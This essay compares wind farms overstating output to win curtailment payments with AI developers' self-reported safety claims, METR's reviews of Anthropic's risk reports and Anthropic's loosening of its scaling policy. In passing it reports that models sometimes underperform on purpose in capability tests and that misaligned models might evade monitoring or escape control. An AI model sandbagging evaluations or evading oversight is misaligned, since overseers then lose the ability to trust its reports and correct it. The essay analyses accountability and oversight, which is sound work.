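Scotland produced 47% of Britain's wind power in 2019 but has less than a tenth of England's population, so much of that power has to travel south. On windy days the lines can't carry it all. The operator then orders some Scottish wind farms to cut their output and buys replacement power closer to the customers.

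An hour before delivery, each farm declares how much it expects to generate and the price at which it would accept curtailment. If the operator curtails the farm, the operator pays it that price for each megawatt-hour below the declared output. The farm also keeps the revenue from power it has already sold. Many older farms receive a subsidy for each megawatt-hour their meters record, so they lose that subsidy on the curtailed output.

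Suppose the wind is strong enough for a farm to produce 80 megawatt-hours in an hour, and the operator tells it to stop completely. The subsidy is £48 per megawatt-hour.

| Declared output | Curtailment price | Payment | Lost subsidy | Farm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MWh | £70 | £5,600 | £3,840 | £1,760 |
| 100 MWh | £70 | £7,000 | £3,840 | £3,160 |
| 80 MWh | £50 | £4,000 | £3,840 | £160 |
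| 100 MWh | £50 | £5,000 | £3,840 | £1,160 |

If the farm declares 20 megawatt-hours that it could not have produced, it earns an extra £1,400 at a price of £70 per megawatt-hour. The farm gives up no subsidy on the nonexistent output, so the whole payment is profit. If the farm had already sold 100 megawatt-hours, the false declaration would also hide a shortfall, because curtailed output counts towards what the farm promised to deliver.

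The rules required farms to declare their best estimate, but farms were not charged for ignoring them. Britain's settlement system already calculated how far each farm strayed from its declaration and multiplied the result by a price of zero.

### The Scottish evidence

Intini and Waterson (2023), in *Strategic behaviour by wind generators*, studied 107 subsidised Scottish wind farms over 509 days in 2018 and 2019. The Western Link, a subsea cable with almost a third of the transmission capacity between Scotland and England, broke down repeatedly and was out of service on about half of those days. The outages gave the economists a cause of curtailment that the farms didn't control.

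They first estimated the chance of curtailment on each day. It was higher when forecasters expected strong wind, when demand was low and when the cable was broken.

They then tested whether the farms' declarations affected how much output the operator cut. With wind forecasts, demand and the state of the cable held constant, each extra megawatt-hour declared was associated with an additional cut of 0.20 to 0.26 megawatt-hours.

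The third step tested whether farms adjust their output, since a farm that generates whenever the wind blows can't respond to prices. Across Britain, each extra £1 on the day-ahead price and subsidy combined was associated with about 5 megawatt-hours more output an hour than the wind forecast implied, and each extra £1 on the price of deviations with about 7 megawatt-hours less. Both effects are small compared with average output of roughly 4,800 megawatt-hours an hour, and the second may partly reflect reverse causation, because a shortage of wind can itself raise the price of deviations.

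Finally, they compared the farms' overstatement with the chance of curtailment from the first step. An increase in that chance from 0 to 100% was associated with an extra 2,100 to 3,400 megawatt-hours of overstatement a day across the group, depending on the statistical method.

On an average day the farms declared about 51,000 megawatt-hours, roughly 7,500 more than they produced, even when curtailed output counts as produced. The excess was about 15% of what they declared. The paper's text also gives a figure above 12,500, which seems to exclude curtailed output. For each megawatt-hour the operator cut, it paid the farms almost £70, and they lost less than £50 in subsidy.

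The evidence that farms overstated their output is stronger than the evidence that they did so more when curtailment was likely. By the paper's averages, overstatement was 11% of declared output on days with curtailment and 26% on days without. The last step doesn't separate windy days from days when curtailment was likely, so a group that always declared 15% too much would also have a bigger gap in megawatt-hours when the wind was strong. But overstatement was a larger share of declared output when the cable was broken (16%) than when it worked (13%), as expected under Intini and Waterson's explanation.

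### From a tip to an inquiry

In February 2024 Bloomberg published a much larger analysis, prompted by a tip from someone who had noticed the pattern in market data. Its journalists examined 30 million records from 2018 to June 2023. They compared declarations with meter readings from periods when the operator had not curtailed the farms. This showed how accurate each farm's declarations usually were, without requiring the journalists to know what it would have produced while switched off.

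Energy Voice reported that 40 of 121 farms overstated their output by at least 10% on average, and 27 of those by at least 20%. If those 40 farms exaggerated at the same rate when curtailed, consumers overpaid by about £51 million. This method underestimates the overpayment to any farm that exaggerated mainly when it expected curtailment. Intini and Waterson's nearly identical figure, £51.1 million, is instead the saving over their 509 days if the operator had paid £50 for every curtailed megawatt-hour.

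Bad forecasting alone should produce both overestimates and underestimates. Bloomberg's *Why Wind Farms Are Getting Paid Millions to Turn Off* (2024) also reports that some farms with accurate forecasts were only a few miles from farms with inaccurate ones. The data can't establish intent, and the companies replied that they tried to be accurate, hired outside forecasters and sometimes found the wind very hard to predict.

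Ofgem opened an inquiry on the day the story appeared. City A.M.'s *Ofgem to investigate claims of wind farms overcharging billpayers millions* quotes Ofgem as promising enforcement if it found "egregious action or market abuse". Two farms from Bloomberg's analysis have since made payments for charging too much to switch off, not for their forecasts. Ofgem announced that Dorenell, in northern Scotland, would pay £5.53 million, and Beatrice, an offshore farm, agreed to pay £33.14 million, according to Bloomberg's *UK Wind Farm to Pay £33 Million for Breaching Market Rules* (2024). Both companies said they had broken the rules unintentionally.

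Energy Voice reported that the Dorenell wind farm had overstated its output by around 26%, and Beatrice by 6% to 10% over eleven months. Excessive prices are probably easier to prove than overstated forecasts, because a regulator can compare the price a farm submitted with the costs it avoided. Ofgem doesn't appear to have published any conclusion about the forecasts.

### A limit on bias

The practical change came from the system operator. National Grid ESO, which ran the system at the time, set out a process for dealing with inaccurate declarations in an open letter. Its successor, NESO, has checked wind farms against fixed thresholds since March 2025. NESO's *Guidance Note* (2026) uses two monthly measures:

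net error = sum of (declared output − metered output) / sum of available capacity

absolute error = sum of |declared output − metered output| / sum of available capacity

For wind and solar, the net error should stay within ±3% and the absolute error below 9.4%. Suppose two farms each have 100 megawatt-hours of available capacity in every period, and their schedules are always off by 8 megawatt-hours. Both have an absolute error of 8%, which is within the limit. The first farm's schedules are too high as often as they are too low, so its net error is zero and it passes both tests. The second farm's schedules are always too high, so its net error is also 8% and it fails the net error test.

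Wind farms' average net error fell from 6.95% in 2023 to 5.03% in 2024 and 3.36% in 2025. Their average absolute error fell from 14.03% to 9.10% between 2023 and 2025. Much of the improvement came before formal monitoring began. The newspaper story, the first draft of the guidance and the prospect of monitoring may all have contributed, but the averages don't show how much each did.

NESO publishes each unit's errors and works with the operators of inaccurate units. After six months, it may send a formal notice to Ofgem as a last resort, but the guidance contains no automatic charge. From January 2027, NESO will also monitor other types of plant, with tighter limits for those that don't depend on the weather.

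The threshold still leaves room for exaggeration. A farm with 100 megawatts of available capacity that produces 30 on average could declare 33 and stay within 3% of capacity while overstating its output by 10%. NESO also has to exclude periods when it curtailed a farm, so a farm could declare honestly most of the time and exaggerate only when the lines were nearly full. The most revealing periods would be those when curtailment looked likely but didn't happen, because the farm had a reason to exaggerate and its declaration could still be compared with its metered output.

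Intini and Waterson propose that the operator could cap curtailment payments slightly above the lost subsidy or charge farms for persistent bias. The last two rows of the table show why the cap isn't enough by itself. At £50 per megawatt-hour, a false declaration of 20 megawatt-hours still earns £1,000, because the farm gives up nothing to get it.

### The same conditions in AI

The British declarations failed because nobody could measure what a farm would have produced, and the farm gained by exaggerating it. AI developers are in a similar position when they report harm that a safeguard prevented. A company might announce that its classifiers blocked 1,000 attempts to get help with a weapon. The company holds the logs and decides what counts as an attempt. Some of those users may have been students, or people who would have failed anyway.

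Developers that hold back a model may also exaggerate what they gave up. For now, the reward for doing so is mostly reputational. But if an agreement to slow AI development compensated companies for delays, as New York compensates some curtailed power producers, the payment would depend on what the withheld model could do and what it might have earned. The developer would have most of the evidence, and an incentive to exaggerate the model's abilities and likely earnings.

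Developers who test their own models for dangerous abilities are tempted to under-report them. A company can choose an easy version of a test, stop testing once it gets a reassuring result, or publish only some of its results. It may also under-report them unknowingly, since models sometimes underperform on purpose.

AI has an advantage over wind here because a tester can give the same model the same task with a safeguard on and then off, while nobody can rerun a windy hour to find out what a farm would have produced. The difference between the two runs shows what the safeguard blocks in a test, but not how many real attackers the safeguard stopped. The UK AI Security Institute did half of such a comparison when it measured OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards off. Outsiders can only make this comparison if the developer gives them access.

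### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risks from its own models. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend.) The rating depends on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

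Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Their main reason for agreeing would be weaker for a more capable model.

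Jurkovic and colleagues could not confirm that Anthropic would have noticed a higher risk. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident in its methods. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

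METR has had better access at other times. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In November 2026, METR published a deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

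In October the reviewers had seen little evidence and published all of their findings. They saw much more in November, but the public could see a much smaller share of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that the redactions mattered.

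One disputed number shows how much a declaration's wording can matter. Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. A billing meter is easily precise enough to detect the 1.5% gap between 1.97 and 2, but no measure of AI research speed is nearly that precise, so "about 2" would have been a fairer description than "less than 2".

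Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Still, METR (2026) has publicly criticised Anthropic, writing in its review of an earlier risk report that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an evaluator that depends on a company's permission can't insist on seeing a document.

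Even an independent auditor would need a clear claim to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Unlike a wind farm's declaration for a half-hour, which has one meaning, "low risk" can mean different things to two careful readers, so both may agree with it for different reasons.

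Anthropic's report included bad news about the company. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists several admitted failings, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring. The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document. These admissions suggest some honesty, but they also show that a company can sincerely describe a safeguard that isn't fully working.

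### How well companies have kept earlier promises

Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 AI companies on eight voluntary commitments, which 15 of the companies made in 2023 and Apple made in 2024. Their detailed rubric gave points for what each company had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

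A zero under this method means that the researchers found no public evidence, not that they found a broken promise. Companies have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their weights. The scores therefore measure how much an outsider could verify, which was almost nothing for weight security.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* relies more on judgement. A panel of independent experts reviews the evidence on each company's safety practices and grades the company. Anthropic received the best grade in the summer 2025 edition, a C+. A panel can recognise that a long policy document is poor, which a checklist may miss, but another panel might grade the same evidence differently. The index also grades safety practices in general, so a company can score badly without breaking any promise.

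In a single case, whether a company broke its commitment often depends on how terms are defined. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, which reports safety tests, only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google had labelled the first release experimental and said it was meeting its commitments.

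In October 2026 the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published nine criticisms of Anthropic. One was that the company had dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply from Amodei, who defended that change as necessary flexibility, accepted that three other decisions could have been handled better, and listed steps that had cost Anthropic money, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons. Both lists are informative, but each man chose his own examples. A fair score would require someone to write down the promises, and what would count as keeping them, before anyone knew the results.

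### Choosing a check

The most direct remedy is to stop relying on the declaration. After Bloomberg's story, Angus MacNeil, who chaired the House of Commons energy committee, said that algorithms and AI should predict farms' output "instead of just taking what those wind farms themselves say", as the Scottish business group AGCC reported. Grid engineers had considered a similar idea years before. A working group's report published by NESO discusses a "Power Available" signal that could replace a farm's own declaration when the operator adjusts the farm's output. If payments depended on such a signal, a farm would gain nothing by declaring too much, but someone would have to protect the signal from tampering.

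For AI, outside testers could measure a withheld model or a safeguard themselves. This works well for abilities that a test can capture but less well for forecasts of future models, because outsiders know less than the developer and have recently underestimated progress.

Auditors can check a random sample when checking everything would cost too much. If a false declaration is worth *G* to a company, auditors examine a share *a* of declarations, and each audit detects a false one with probability *d*, then the penalty has to exceed

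*G* / (*a* × *d*)

If a wind farm gains £1,400 from a false declaration, and auditors check one declaration in five and detect half of the false ones they check, the penalty would have to exceed £14,000 to make false declarations unprofitable on average. The AI developer in the earlier example gained $417 million by releasing a model a month early. With the same chance of detection, its penalty would have to exceed $4.17 billion, far above the $1.5 billion maximum that the EU could impose on it. Since developers release only a few major models a year, auditors could examine every release and choose at random which claims to test in depth.

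Who hires the auditor also matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund that assigns evaluators, so that no evaluator would depend on one company for its next job.

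Whistleblowers can reveal what an audit misses. The tip to Bloomberg came from someone who had studied market data, which was possible because British farms' declarations and meter readings are both available. AI developers keep most of the equivalent records private, so a warning would usually have to come from an employee. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, departing staff could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. California's SB 53 now bans retaliation against employees who report serious dangers or violations, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Those protections mainly cover staff whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, so engineers elsewhere in the company may have less protection. Whistleblowers also can't report a problem nobody has noticed, so none could have exposed Anthropic's classifier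 gap before it was discovered.

A penalty for persistent bias does not require proof of intent. If honest errors are equally likely to fall either way, an honest developer has a 1 in 64 chance of missing in its own favour six times in a row. At four major releases a year, six misses would take 18 months to observe, compared with the 16 years needed to detect the overconfident ranges discussed earlier.

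The weakness of this test is that honest AI forecasters have also missed in the same direction recently. A regulator could allow for shared surprises by comparing each developer's errors with its competitors', as Bloomberg's reporters did with farms a few miles apart. If every company underestimated the next generation of models by a similar amount, the most likely explanation would be an unexpected advance. If one company kept underestimating its models' dangerous abilities while its competitors did not, the regulator would have good reason to send in an auditor.

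## Changing a promise after it has been made

An auditor who compares a result with a promise will find nothing wrong if the company rewrote the promise just before the result came in. Electricity markets prevent this by letting producers revise their schedules only until a fixed time. AI developers can revise their safety frameworks whenever they like, and Anthropic has revised its framework eight times since 2023.

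### How a producer revises a schedule

Suppose a European wind farm sells 100 megawatt-hours in the day-ahead market at $50 each, for one hour of the following evening. By morning the forecast has dropped to 80. The owner can buy the missing 20 from another producer in the intraday market, say at $58 each, which cuts the farm's commitment to 80. The commitment becomes final at gate closure. If the farm then delivers 75, the owner pays the deviation price only on the shortfall of five.

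With *D* for the day-ahead price, *I* for the intraday price and *R* for the deviation price, *Q*₀ for the original schedule, *Q*₁ for the revised one and *q* for the delivered quantity:

revenue = *D* × *Q*₀ + *I* × (*Q*₁ − *Q*₀) + *R* × (*q* − *Q*₁)

| Deviation price | Revenue if the owner revises to 80 | Revenue if the owner keeps 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | $3,440 | $3,000 |
| $45 | $3,615 | $3,875 |

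The revision costs $160, because the owner sold 20 megawatt-hours for $1,000 and bought them back for $1,160. Whether the revision was worth making depends on a deviation price that nobody knows yet. The original sale stays on the record and still settles at $50 per megawatt-hour.

Customers lose nothing when the farm promises less, because another producer has agreed to supply the 20 megawatt-hours. But when an AI developer loosens a limit, nobody else takes over the precaution it dropped.

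In Britain the gate closes an hour before each half-hour of delivery, and after that a plant's owner can't change the sales it has promised to deliver. If the plant then breaks down, the owner must tell the system operator how much it can still produce, so that the operator can find a replacement. The owner still pays for the shortfall.

Producers also don't set the rules they are judged by. India's regulator can narrow the tolerance band, and it announced the steps years ahead, but wind farm operators can't widen it. An AI developer's safety framework contains both its promises and the rules for deciding whether it kept them, and the developer can change either.

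### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had such a framework. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter levels for more capable models. The company would pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

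*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how an escape clause in a footnote expanded. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to stop. The second version allowed this if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

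Anthropic published that second version in October 2024, with a review of how well it had followed the first. The company reported finishing its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold safety buffer, and the new policy no longer required a buffer of a fixed size. The company said that short deadlines produced rushed, poorer tests and that nobody could yet estimate a buffer with confidence. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk.

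These are reasonable explanations, and Anthropic disclosed the lapses voluntarily. But in both cases it responded to missing a requirement by relaxing that requirement. A power producer may also ask for easier rules, but the old rules still govern settlement for the hours it has already missed.

On May 14, 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with the skill and access to steal a model's weights. Until then, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that a single thief among the staff added little to it. Anthropic may well be right, but it changed the requirement when it already knew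 which model would have to meet it and roughly how well its security would do.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its AI R&D-4 threshold, which a model would cross if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer included that threshold.

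| Earlier policy | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | Dropped, except in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Safeguards set out for two levels beyond current models | Safeguards set out for the next level only |
| Stronger security against state-level thieves at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| A written case that risks are acceptable once a model reaches AI R&D-4 | Dropped, with a similar recommendation to the industry at a higher threshold |
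| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons | Kept |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change: it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company could hardly meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND that describes security good enough to stop the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it had rejected the option of defining its future safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, because that would go against the spirit of the policy.

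In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated goals that the company grades publicly but doesn't treat as hard commitments. It also began publishing Risk Reports every three to six months, which cover some models that only its staff can use. The company must say so if it thinks a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as risky. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, must both approve.

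Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires outside review only when a report covers a model that has passed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers see a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or live with, be related to or be in a relationship with anyone who works there.

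Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July, and not always in its own favour. In April it gave the trust the power to demand an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it relaxed the rule on which staff must see the unredacted Risk Reports, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Version 3.4, from 8 July, was still in force in early December, according to Anthropic.

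### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do if its competitors are in certain positions. "Highly capable" here means past the automated research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
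| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' protection | Yes |
| Strong evidence that one competitor has a much better safeguard, at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promises to delay don't cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together in AI development and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor evidence that every other company is safe. Anthropic admits in the same appendix that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

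That lack of information matters more than it did under the earlier policy. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't keep up, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. If nobody can tell what competitors are doing, the safeguards stay at the level they started from. If every developer adopted a clause like the one in the middle row, each could wait indefinitely for evidence about the others.

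Electricity producers don't need such clauses. A wind farm owes its 100 megawatt-hours whether or not the farm next door delivers, and it doesn't lose customers by being more reliable than its neighbor.

### Karnofsky's case for looser promises

Holden Karnofsky, whose account of if-then commitments appeared at the start, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. Speaking for himself rather than the company, he defended it at length, though he thinks it came too late.

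Part of Karnofsky's argument is that the right promise is hard to choose in advance. A rigid promise stops a company from doing the wrong thing later if the company guessed well, but it can also stop the company from doing the right thing if the guess was bad. Staff then spend their time satisfying the wording and start to resent safety work in general. His example is Anthropic's old policy, which led the company to concentrate its security work on protecting model weights, in particular by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thinks that was a fair bet, but he worries that it drew effort away from dull, general improvements that would have protected the company against many more kinds of attack.

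He also says he felt enormous pressure in Anthropic's own risk assessments to find that models had not crossed the policy's higher thresholds, though he doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable decisions. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have obliged the company to stop or slow down, at great cost. Wind farm operators face the same temptation when their payments depend on what they declare.

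In 2023 Karnofsky imagined that a company would cross a single line, show the world that its model was dangerous, and use the evidence to win support for regulation. Instead, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of weapons misuse was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic adds that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

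Trials can easily leave this much doubt, as in the earlier example with 50 novices in each group. A company that promises to pause until it can show that risk is low might stay paused for as long as the doubt lasts, possibly for years. One that promises to pause only when it can show that risk is high may not stop until long after the danger appears.

Karnofsky doubts that one company's pause would achieve much. He thinks some developers just behind the frontier would see it as an opportunity. Since the company couldn't prove the danger, the public might see the pause as a false alarm and pay less attention next time. He also suggests that a company leading the race is better placed to propose a truce than one that has dropped out. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but says he can't define them well enough to promise one.

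### Evidence that the old policy worked

Karnofsky is equally clear that the old policy led Anthropic to build protections it would not otherwise have had. His main evidence is the defence against jailbreaks used to get help with biological and chemical weapons. Researchers prioritised the classifiers that block such requests largely because the policy required strong resistance to jailbreaks.

Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the live product and keep them cheap and fast. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decided whom to exempt, and made sure partner companies that sell access to the models ran the same checks. These people had different managers and priorities. Because the requirement was public and the company's leaders supported it, a senior official responsible for the policy could hold all of them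 to it. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result justified the effort, but he doubts the work would have been done otherwise.

This account comes from an insider, and we can't compare Anthropic with a version of itself that had no such policy. Other companies later built similar classifiers under looser frameworks, so some of the work might have happened anyway. The account is believable mainly because Karnofsky was arguing for replacing the policy and had little reason to exaggerate its benefits.

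The classifiers also pose a problem for Karnofsky's argument, because they came from a requirement the company had to meet before its next release, and missing a roadmap goal has no such consequence. Karnofsky answers that most of the pressure came from everyone knowing the goal, from embarrassment and from performance reviews, and that these remain. He also thinks people work harder towards a goal they can reach, much as a runner gets more from chasing a personal best than a world record.

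Anthropic has reached some of its roadmap goals. One, set with "moderate confidence", was to find jailbreaks of its own biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The company also wrote the report used to judge whether it had succeeded.

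### The critics and GovAI's assessment

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise to stop. Williams and Freund note that some of them lost trust in Anthropic because the company had let the promise seem more binding than it was, given the escape clause. Karnofsky agrees that Anthropic is responsible for that impression, but replies that the policy was always a first version and that people should judge each change on its merits rather than assume that any loosening is a betrayal.

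That reply places a heavy burden on outsiders, who usually have less information than the company. A promise is valuable because outsiders don't have to reassess the merits every time.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the strategy behind the policy. Anthropic hopes to start what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens, but thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is still "woefully inadequate" and that by staying in front the company also draws others into a race for more powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges the tension and answers that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead, and that it has the most influence when it leads.

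GovAI's reviewers began with a rather negative view of the rewrite and became more positive. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that Anthropic still largely judges its own work. They think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain level.

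Williams and Freund concluded that Anthropic should drop the pause promise openly and explain why, after comparing this with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and honoured it, which would have meant falling behind. It could also have kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk.

Anthropic could also have dropped the promise for future models while keeping it for those it had already begun to train, an option that comparison leaves out. Karnofsky comes close to this idea when he argues that changing a promise early and on principle is better than changing it at the last possible moment. He had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025, which counts against the suspicion that Anthropic changed its policy because of Opus 4.6. But outsiders saw only that a threshold disappeared two weeks after the company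 had found it hard to apply.

### A threshold crossed in November 2026

The new policy's threshold for automated research is met, among other ways, when AI's contribution to research plausibly explains a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic clarified this definition in April and narrowed it in July. Under the July wording, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools made research much faster but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed steady. This wording took effect a week before the date the August Risk Report applies to. METR later found it plausible that Anthropic had nevertheless crossed the threshold by that date.

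*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of one paragraph in the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a sharp acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it. In an amendment on 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold, a decision it based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

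Karnofsky says the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down if it declared that a threshold of this kind had been crossed, unless far stronger safeguards were ready. The current policy calls for ambitious security research, complete records of AI development, alignment tests and a Risk Report with outside review. The promises to delay probably don't apply, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

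Karnofsky had predicted that milder consequences would make honest declarations easier, and Anthropic did make one. The law may be part of the reason, because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus.

The company later slowed down anyway. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. It will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that no security incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

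A month earlier, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz had interpreted the original prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The delay counts against that interpretation, and against the view that no company can slow down alone, but it doesn't yet show that others will follow. Outsiders also can't check the six-week delay, because they never saw the schedule it is measured against.

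### What other developers and the law allow

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025 also leave room for change.

| Developer | Who decides on changes | What competitors' behaviour allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board, after consulting the trust | No promise to delay unless it leads or its competitors are safe |
| OpenAI | Its leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group | Weaker safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
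| Google DeepMind | The company | Adopting some protections only if others do |

OpenAI attaches the most conditions to lowering its requirements in response to another developer's release. It must first confirm that the other system has been released, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI's clause is better than Google DeepMind's more general one because outsiders can check the announcement and, to some extent, the competitor's release. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

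None of the three has to give advance notice of a change. Anthropic promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect and to record the differences, so it could announce a looser limit and rely on it the same day.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Signatories of the EU's code of practice keep a log of changes and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. These rules create a record and require reasons, but they don't stop a company from changing a limit after it has seen a test result. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from the framework it wrote to comply with SB 53, so the state may not be able to enforce the promises that people argue about most.

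### Writing a gate closure for AI

A gate closure for AI would be a moment after which a developer could still tighten the limits on a particular model at any time, but could no longer loosen them. In electricity markets, gate closure restricts changes in both directions, since a surplus and a shortfall both disrupt the grid. Extra caution about a dangerous model, however, mostly burdens the developer.

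The deadline for changing a promise has to fall before the developer knows the outcome. The start of pretraining is a better deadline than a calendar date, which would be simple but which a company could arrange its tests around. Pretraining starts before anyone can test the model, and an auditor can confirm the start from records of when the chips began running. Before then, the developer would deposit a dated copy of its limits with a trusted outsider, as Belfield's proposal for confidential declarations would allow.

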